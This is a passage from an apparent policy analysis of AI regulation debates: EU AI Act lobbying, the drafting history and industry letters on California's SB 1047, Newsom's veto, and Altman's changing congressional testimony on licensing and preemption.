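The clearest documented change to follow a company's request was to the Act, before drafting of the Code began. In April 2022 a report for two Parliament committees proposed to classify as high-risk any system producing text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". In its white paper, OpenAI objected that this would cover GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E because of what they could in theory produce. It suggested relying instead on the draft Act's separate duty to tell people when content came from an AI. Parliament's version of June 2023 left the clause out. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

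OpenAI may not have caused the change. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category, and some conservative members of Parliament thought the idea too broad. That objection was reasonable, because nearly every competent language model can write text that passes for a person's. The cuts made in the last round of talks are a better reason for concern. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the December deal removed most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left most general-purpose models subject only to transparency rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive credited the improvements to work "on the finish line".

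Company influence on the Code is harder to trace. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, came close to promoting the companies' role when she described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

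Yet the companies did not all get what they wanted. In early 2025, Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and later made nearly the same complaint about the final version. Companies had information the drafters needed, such as which tests work and what they cost. Signatories still have a say in how the Code works in practice, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

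## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have written into law much of what AI companies had promised voluntarily, and the governor vetoed it. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had published an outline in September 2023. Labs would have to "practice responsible scaling", his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. They would test their most advanced models and tell the state what they planned to do if they found dangers. The full bill followed in February 2024. Its opponents explained their reasons in dated letters, and legislators amended the bill several times between letters, so it matters which version each letter attacked.

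### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. A covered model that was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data, counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that training the most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of the operations in the main threshold, so Wiener's bill was aimed mostly at the next generation of models.

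The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

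The developer of a covered model would have had to:

1. protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut down its training and every copy under the developer's control;
2. write a safety and security protocol before training began, covering tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, then publish a redacted copy and follow it;
3. test the model before release, and not release it if the risk of a critical harm was unreasonable;
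4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report;
5. send the state's attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours;
6. let employees report dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

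The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but it would not have required anyone to get a licence.

The protocol was close to the safety frameworks that several developers already had, but the bill added enforcement. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a violation stopped.

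Courts would have judged whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" partly by comparing its protocol to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer whose practices were better than its competitors' would therefore have had an advantage in court.

### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The main change in June concerned the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most of the bill by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The privacy committee agreed and abolished the exemption, which made the bill stricter by subjecting every covered model to the full set of duties.

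Most of the August changes favored the companies. Anthropic (2024) had requested several of them from the Assembly's appropriations committee in July.

| | June and July 2024 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board | A board and an existing state agency, with no division |
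| Executive's yearly statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and copies the developer controlled | Only models and copies the developer controlled |
| Penalties before any harm | Broadly available, as Anthropic read the July text | Only for an imminent threat, though a court could order a company to comply sooner |
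| Outside audits | From 2028 in the June text | From 2026 |

The audits are the exception, since legislators brought them forward by two years.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

Jason Kwon wrote OpenAI's letter opposing the bill on 21 August, two days after the largest set of amendments. The letter mentions the Board of Frontier Models but not the abolished division, so he was attacking the softened bill. He made little use of other opponents' complaints about drafting. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was exaggerating slightly, because Kwon did object to letting the attorney general and a state board oversee protocols about weapons of mass destruction. But his objection was to who would enforce them, and he did not argue that protocols,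 audits or a shutdown capability were bad ideas in themselves.

The most specific argument in the letter that does not depend on OpenAI's own conduct is about expertise. OpenAI said that if states competed with Washington for the few people who understand these risks, both would end up with less expertise. OpenAI also accepted that states could legislate on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

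Kwon mentions the companies' White House pledges twice in the letter. In one passage he lists them with international declarations as proof that the federal government was already active. Only the other mention, in his remark about OpenAI's existing practices, is an appeal to responsible culture in the strict sense.

The argument that Congress should regulate AI instead of California relies on companies' good conduct more than its wording suggests. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one would widen access to research computing, and one would pay for AI education. None of these would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. If California deferred to Congress and Congress passed only those bills, the companies' own practices would be the main protection. Wiener wrote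 that he agreed Congress should ideally handle the problem but was "skeptical" that it would, PYMNTS reported.

Kwon's warning that companies might leave California was shared outside industry. He was quoting Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who feared that developers would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply doesn't address Lofgren's fear that companies might withhold models from California.

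### Andreessen Horowitz's legal objections

Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote a letter on 2 August opposing the bill's 3 July text. It is the most detailed of the opponents' letters, and much of it was right about that version.

Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that the bill's shutdown duty covered only models within a developer's control. The firm replied that the bill's definition set this limit for modified copies but not for covered models themselves, and the June text does read that way. This mattered for open-source developers, who publish their models' weights and cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The final text applied the limit to covered models as well.

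The firm also made a more careful argument about perjury than the slogan that developers could go to jail. Wiener was correct that an honest mistake is not perjury, and the firm largely accepted this. But the certificate had to include estimates of how much harm a model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail. The firm argued that executives would be swearing to guesses, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificate. Legislators removed the perjury clause but kept the requirement for estimates.

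Other complaints also preceded changes to the bill, and may have led to them. The July text's main explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, replaced it. The firm had warned that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request, and the final text exempts protocols and audit reports from such requests.

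The letter is less convincing on start-ups. The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, a gap that the $10 million floor later filled. But it also claimed that early-stage companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several start-ups had raised more than that from investors, which is different from spending it on computing power for one model. The firm added that growing computing power would soon bring many more models over the threshold.

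The August amendments did not address some of the firm's objections. The firm argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states, and also that developers could avoid it by moving out of California. The second argument tends to weaken the first, since a law that a company can escape by moving puts less of a burden on business elsewhere. The firm argued more persuasively that auditors would have no agreed measures of AI safety to use.

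The firm also called the bill "unnecessary" because existing law already forbids building bioweapons or launching large cyberattacks. This resembles the redundancy claim, but it relies on criminal law rather than good behaviour, so it is not an appeal to culture. Its weakness is that those laws punish attackers without requiring developers to check beforehand whether their models would help an attacker.

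In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz called itself and its colleagues "responsible and committed members of California's business community". The firm was responding to what it took to be an accusation of fearmongering. The phrase describes good corporate citizenship rather than a safety practice, and none of the letter's arguments depend on it.

### Meta, Google and the trade groups

Meta's letter came in June, before the main concessions. Rob Sherman, a privacy and policy executive, wrote that the company shared Wiener's goal of safe development but that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The argument about missing standards does not depend on the shared goal, which is a courtesy in a letter of this kind. It also weakens the appeal to corporate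 culture, because if there is no accepted way to show that a model is safe, a company's statement that it already develops models safely is hard to check.

Sherman's other objection was that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives this some support. The bill made the original developer answer for modified copies of a model until somebody had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune them, though OpenAI had told customers that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range. Its remedy was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027. The later change to a standard of reasonable care probably helped more, because a developer can take reasonable care to prevent misuse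 even if it cannot rule it out.

ThePrint reported that Google also sent Wiener a letter setting out concerns. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had all written at length but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. They may have had bigger worries, so their silence doesn't show that they opposed the protections. Still, a company confident in its safety culture could have endorsed these protections more easily than any other part of the bill.

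The trade groups' objections ranged from precise to sweeping. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. This objection was to the limited duty exemption, so the June amendments made it obsolete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent on 22 August, called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work. Five days later, eight groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties, and recommended punishing people who misuse AI instead. That described the record in 2024 fairly, but it is a weaker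 reason for waiting, because a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be in place before one happens.

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition *Floor Alert* (2024) made the clearest appeal to the companies' pledges. On 23 August, it told Assembly members that a national approach was better and that this was why "many of our members" had signed the White House pledges. This argument relies on the pledges as a substitute for a law, but a law would also have reached the members that had not signed. The *Floor Alert* also said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill, although the Chamber's earlier complaints about certifying untrained models and shutting down copies outside a developer's control had both led to amendments.

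The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that includes Meta and IBM, opened its statement with a commitment to safety too, but then argued from the burden on open-source developers and start-ups. Sorted by whether they would survive if the companies did no safety work at all, the opponents' objections come out like this:

| Objection | Raised by | Would it stand without any safety work? |
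| --- | --- | --- |
| National security is a federal matter, and state laws would conflict | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | Yes, but companies' own practices fill the gap until Congress acts |
| Companies or engineers will leave, and America will lose its lead | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Yes |
| Terms are vague and safety standards do not exist | Andreessen Horowitz, Meta | Yes |
| Perjury, new liability and costs for start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz | Yes |
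| The bill breaches the US Constitution | Andreessen Horowitz | Yes |
| Open-source developers cannot comply | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, AI Alliance | Yes |
| The law should punish people who misuse AI | Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice | Yes |
| The harms are theoretical | NetChoice | Yes |
| The requirements are premature | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Partly, since somebody has to manage the risk in the meantime |
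| Companies have signed federal commitments and follow them | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | No |

Opponents of SB 1047 mostly argued about jurisdiction, competition and drafting, rather than asking California to trust companies. Companies were not the only ones to make these arguments. After the August amendments, Californian members of Congress acknowledged that legislators had changed the bill "substantially" but still objected to its basic design, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

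### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was the only large developer to say what changes would win its support. In a letter of 23 July, it said it did not support the July text and objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. It argued that safety testing was too new a science for a state agency to know what an adequate protocol looked like. It cited its own experience, saying that its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and that the first product launch under the policy still "uncovered many ambiguities". It also wanted to drop rules it considered irrelevant to catastrophes, such as one on uniform pricing for access to models, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

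Anthropic proposed replacing enforcement before harm with deterrence. Every large developer would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a weakness in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. The company thought this might appeal even to sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in "at their own peril".

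If a company that doubts the risk turns out to be wrong, the catastrophe harms other people as well as the company, which may not have the money to compensate them. Anthropic's proposal partly addressed this problem by keeping enforcement before harm for imminent, catastrophic risks, but a court would have to recognise such a risk in time.

Anthropic denied that the private sector had "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks, and it did not rely on premise 2 of the appeal to culture, that companies will keep behaving well without a law. It used its own good practice to argue for regulation. Applying its policy to two launches had been a reasonable burden, it said, so other companies that could afford a $100 million model could manage the same.

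On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, placing the amended bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). He judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and added, "we are not certain of this". He thought the main benefit would be more honesty from companies about safety. Some still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its tests. He still worried about the powers of the state agency that would write the rules for auditors and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred, and he thought the whistleblower protections were too broad.

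In August 2024, Anthropic described the protocols the bill required as flexible policies whose details were up to each company. A year later, while endorsing Wiener's next bill, it used harsher language, writing of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the 2024 effort. Both descriptions have some basis in the text, because the bill left the contents of the protocol fairly open but prescribed audits, shutdown capability and much else.

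### Wiener's reply

All summer, Senator Scott Wiener answered the companies by pointing to their own commitments. He wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator on 1 July that the large labs had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing" (Wiener, 2024). In August he told OpenAI that the bill asked labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", and when the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, his office said that it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had made. The privacy committee was a little more guarded, referring to "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

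Wiener was right that companies had already committed to testing. They had promised at the White House to test their models, and in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and hold back models they could not make safe. But neither pledge included a yearly independent audit, an executive's signed statement to the attorney general, a duty to be able to shut everything down, or penalties tied to the cost of training. A company could keep all its promises and still reasonably object to these requirements. Wiener's reply is therefore strong against the objection that testing is too burdensome, but weak against objections to the audits.

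He also argued that the commitments should not be left voluntary because they "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". This objection directly challenges premise 2, and it applies even if neither OpenAI nor Google was behaving badly in 2024.

Wiener also oversold the bill at times. He told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". According to the committee's June analysis, an imminent threat to public safety would also be enough, and Anthropic found wider powers in the July text. Companies therefore had some reason to read the bill themselves rather than rely on his account.

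### Two former employees

On 23 August, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders, challenging the idea that the company could be trusted. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe, and resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely and honestly.

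They cited OpenAI's request that departing staff sign away their right to criticise it, under threat of losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. They said that GPT-4 had been released early in India, in violation of the company's internal safety procedures, and that OpenAI had claimed strict security despite a major breach and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also quoted the former head of the team working to control smarter-than-human AI, who said on leaving that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

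Outsiders rarely get this kind of evidence about culture, because it concerns what happened when safety was inconvenient. It comes from two people who had fallen out with the company and who chose incidents that supported their case. They conceded that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe, but they thought this was because the models were weak, not because the safeguards were strong. The demand for silence also helps explain why they cared so much about the whistleblower clause. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from using employment terms to stop staff taking a serious safety concern to the attorney general, but it would not have protected staff who went to a newspaper.

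Saunders and Kokotajlo shared Wiener's view that companies had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would require companies to show the public that they were keeping their word. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had named its concerns, asked for changes and then revised its view. They accused OpenAI of arguing in bad faith, and pointed out that it had raised similar fears of leaving the EU over its AI Act but had stayed.

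Their evidence bears on only one small part of Kwon's letter, the remark about OpenAI's existing practices. If every incident happened as they described it, that remark would be worth very little, but the incidents don't bear on whether California or the federal government should regulate weapons risks. On that question, they argued separately that Congress was not going to pass meaningful rules, and could override California's if it ever did.

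### Newsom's veto

The Senate gave its final approval on 29 August by 29 votes to 9. A month later, on 29 September, Newsom vetoed the bill. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), picked out his warning that it could give the public a "false sense of security". In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three connected reasons:

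- The bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model, so that a large system doing something basic would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and so might not keep pace with the technology.

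Opponents had made versions of all three of Newsom's objections. According to Wiener's July letter, Y Combinator had argued that computing power might be a poor measure of future risk. Andreessen Horowitz had called the thresholds arbitrary, but it feared the bill would catch too many small companies, while Newsom feared it would miss dangerous small models. The firm had also said that regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers. Nearly everyone in industry had said that the science was immature, including Anthropic, which ended up leaning towards the bill.

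Newsom rejected much of the rest of the industry's case. OpenAI had mainly argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, but Newsom replied that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also rejected the claim that the harms were only theoretical, disagreeing with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors and said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave.

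Newsom also did not say in his veto message that the companies' own practices or pledges made a law unnecessary. That appeal to responsible culture had been a small part of the opponents' letters. A veto message is a public justification and may leave out the reasons that mattered most to the governor, but nothing in this one suggests that he was relying on the companies' good behaviour.

Newsom's reasons for the veto vary in strength. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural response is to extend the bill to small models, but the veto left both kinds without its safeguards. His point about how a system is used applies better to one that screens job applicants than to the harms in this bill, because a general chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone runs it. When he discussed keeping pace with the technology, he did not mention that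 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

But the agency could lower only the threshold for the number of operations, not the $100 million cost threshold, which makes his objection stronger than his critics allowed. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given ability costs less to train, so it would eventually have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the bill, however dangerous it was. The privacy committee noted this problem in June and said the legislature might have to pass another law to fix it.

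Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while the bill could still be amended. He said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on what the state should do instead, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, according to his office's *What They Are Saying*.

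## Executives' testimony to Congress and the campaign against state laws

Executives who testify to Congress have to answer whatever senators ask, whereas a company chooses what to put in a letter to a governor. Transcripts therefore show how much executives rely on claims of their own good conduct under questioning. They also show how OpenAI's position changed between 2023 and 2025, as AI companies began lobbying for a single federal approach in place of state laws.

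### Zuckerberg in 2018

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before two Senate committees. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users through a personality quiz. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he admitted that Facebook had taken too narrow a view of its responsibilities: "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." He wrote that about 15,000 people worked on security and content review, and promised more than 20,000 by the end of the year, at a significant cost to profits. On political advertising he wrote that "we aren't waiting for legislation to act", though he also supported a bill that would make disclosure compulsory.

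Senator Lindsey Graham asked Mark Zuckerberg why Congress should let Facebook regulate itself. According to CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018), Zuckerberg answered that his position was "not that there should be no regulation" and that the real question was "what is the right regulation". He agreed to send Graham some proposals. He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a requirement to notify users of a data breach within 72 hours "makes sense to me".

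Zuckerberg thus never argued that Facebook's good conduct made a law unnecessary. Senator John Kennedy came closer to that view. Bloomberg's *Senators Tell Facebook CEO the Days of Self-Regulation May End* (2018) reported that Kennedy told Zuckerberg he did not want to vote to regulate Facebook but would if he had to, and added, "A lot of that depends on you". If regulation is a punishment for bad behaviour, a company can avoid it by apologising and hiring more staff.

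The scandal showed the weakness of relying on unchecked promises. In 2015 Facebook had made the quiz's author and the others who held the data certify that they had deleted it. The company arranged a forensic audit only three years later, after journalists told it that Cambridge Analytica might have kept the data.

### Altman proposes a licence

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing in May 2023 by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The main witness was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman began with points typical of an appeal to responsible culture. He called OpenAI "an unusual company", governed by a non-profit, and said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. But he also said government regulation would be "critical" and suggested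 licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability.

When Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman gave three:

1. He would create an agency to license work on AI "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported.
2. He would set safety standards, including "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". One might check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
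3. He would require audits by independent experts, and not only by the company or the agency. HygoNews carries this part of the exchange.

Altman's licensing proposal was stricter than SB 1047, which required no licence. GeekWire reported that he also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Critics suspected that licences would keep out competitors. Whatever his motive, he treated OpenAI's testing as a reason to make everyone test.

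IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself", and to require companies to assess the impact of high-risk uses. For everything else she relied more on companies' internal governance, citing IBM's AI ethics board as an example. The binding rules she proposed would have applied, for example, to a bank using a model to judge loan applications, but not to the developer that trained the model.

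### Altman under questioning in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed nearly all regulation of AI. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential".

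In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Su and Smith agreed, and Smith warned that preapproval requirements, including those of states, would slow innovation.

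Cruz's question was loaded, because the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. Senator Brian Schatz said he knew of nobody on the committee, even among Democrats, who was proposing European-style preapproval. Cruz also said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of California's legislature had passed it. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) overstates Altman's answer by summarising it as opposition to making developers vet their own systems, when he was rejecting a "heavy handed" form of government approval. Two years earlier, however, Altman had proposed an agency that would license developers and set tests a model must pass before release, which is a system of prior approval.

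Earlier in the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell had asked the witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set AI standards. Three of the four said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early, and that a government body could adopt them "once the industry figures out what they should be".

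| | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government approval before release | An agency should license the most capable systems | "Disastrous", if heavy-handed |
| Who sets standards | Government, with tests a model must pass | Industry first, then a government body may adopt them |
| Is self-regulation enough? | No, regulation will be "critical" | "No. I think some policy is good." |
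| OpenAI's character | "An unusual company" | "Not a normal company and never will be" |

The last entry comes from the opening of his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025).

Altman came closest to an appeal to responsible culture in the exchange about standards. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, understood him to suggest that industry could be trusted to work out the right standards and guardrails by itself. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but his example was a technical protocol as important as the ones that run the web. It makes sense for engineers to settle such a protocol first, because companies that choose a bad one mostly hurt themselves. A standard for how dangerous a model may be is different, because the companies writing it would be deciding how much risk other people should bear.

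Cruz, the chairman, made a purer version of the appeal than any of the witnesses when he mocked colleagues who wanted official guidance on best practice "as if AI engineers lack the intelligence to responsibly build AI without the bureaucrats". But the case for outside rules rests mainly on what a company's incentives lead intelligent people to do, and the engineers at Lehman Brothers' risk desks were intelligent too.

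### How Altman explained the change

Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". He gave no other explanation for his greater caution about regulation and did not say what he had learned.

In 2023, by Altman's own account, ChatGPT was still a curiosity. By 2025 more than 500 million people used it every week, and OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion programme of data centres. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that American companies had a close competitor. President Trump had replaced President Biden and wanted to remove what he saw as barriers to AI. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was mostly representing his business and fitting in with the new mood. That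 seems likely, but Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind about what regulators would do with a licensing power.

Most of what he said in 2025 did not depend on OpenAI having a safety programme. His argument was about competition with China. He said that if rules on data, computing or products were stricter than other countries', people would use a better product made elsewhere.

Altman gave Schatz one reason to expect companies to behave well, which was that people want products that are generally safe. He said passengers do not think about testing an aeroplane themselves before they board. But an American airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a federal agency has certified the design. That approval is part of the reason passengers can trust the plane, and Altman had just agreed that requiring the same kind of approval for AI would be disastrous.

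### The written answers

Senators also sent the witnesses questions after the hearing. OpenAI had time to draft its replies, and they reveal more about its pledges than its live testimony does.

Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI replied that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology". It was clearer about the Seoul commitments, saying that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. Schatz then asked whether each set of commitments would survive OpenAI's planned change of corporate structure, and both times OpenAI repeated its general statement about safe development. The company may simply have been avoiding a phrase with Biden's name in it. Still, premise 2 of the appeal to culture is that good practice will last, and OpenAI did not confirm that either set of commitments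 would outlast the reorganisation.

OpenAI answered other questions about rules by describing its own practices. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether voluntary cybersecurity standards for large models would help to establish trust, OpenAI listed its own security measures but did not say whether such standards would help. When Senator Edward Markey asked whether AI tools need guardrails against harmful use, it replied, "Yes and we have usage policies". OpenAI writes and enforces these policies itself. They restrict what customers may do with its models but do not limit which models it may release.

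On culture, OpenAI said it had worked to make staff feel responsible for raising safety concerns, and pointed to a policy that forbids retaliation. Nine months earlier, two former employees had told California's governor that the company dismissed a colleague partly for raising such concerns. In its reply, OpenAI gave no example of anyone using the policy successfully, which would have been much better evidence.

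Some answers were evasive, but when Cantwell asked again about NIST, OpenAI described useful work for it, such as improving the science of testing models and helping to reconcile different countries' rules on frontier risks. This was noticeably more favorable than the earlier answer, "I do not think we need it".

### A voluntary partnership in place of state law

In March 2025, two months before the hearing, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI developers. Participating companies would work with federal experts on national security risks and in return get relief from state laws. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

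In a written answer to Cantwell, OpenAI called its work with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models by agreement with their developers, "a good model" for protecting national security through voluntary cooperation. The institute had expertise, and a company might well show it things that it would hide from a prosecutor. But the institute could neither order a company to delay a release nor fine one that stopped cooperating.

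The reasoning behind the proposal has three steps: fifty sets of state rules would be a burden, so the federal government should take the lead, and the federal arrangement should be voluntary. Many people who favour strict regulation accept the first two. The third does not follow from them, because Congress could replace fifty binding laws with one binding law. A company that wants a voluntary scheme needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that developers will act responsibly without compulsion. In a debate about federalism, the case for a voluntary scheme can therefore rely on the appeal to corporate culture without anyone stating it.

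OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 had the same gap. The 2025 proposal went further because it would have preempted the state laws in exchange for the voluntary arrangement.

### The case for one national standard

The objection to a patchwork of state laws is nevertheless serious. A developer releases the same model in Wyoming and California, and cannot easily train a separate version for each. Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Intrator added that a company might spend a great deal on a data centre and then be unable to use it fully because of a new state law. Large companies can afford lawyers in every state, so conflicting rules would probably hurt small ones most. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, so it knows more than any state about some of the worst risks.

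Smith also said that the United States never passed a national privacy law while Europe passed two, and that most large American companies now apply European standards at home because it is more efficient. He concluded that a country with no model of its own cannot influence other countries' models: "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing."

His example also shows that companies usually cope with conflicting rules by following the strictest ones everywhere. That makes a patchwork of state laws less chaotic than the phrase "fifty different sets" suggests. But it also means that California legislators make rules for people in Ohio who cannot vote for them, a democratic problem that a federal law would solve.

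The size of the burden is harder to judge. Altman said that many of the state bills he had in mind were only proposals, and most bills fail. Many of those that pass concern matters such as deepfakes or hiring, which have little to do with how a developer tests a frontier model. All of these arguments favour a federal standard over state standards, but they do not support a period with neither, which Congress considered next.

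### The moratorium and the executive order

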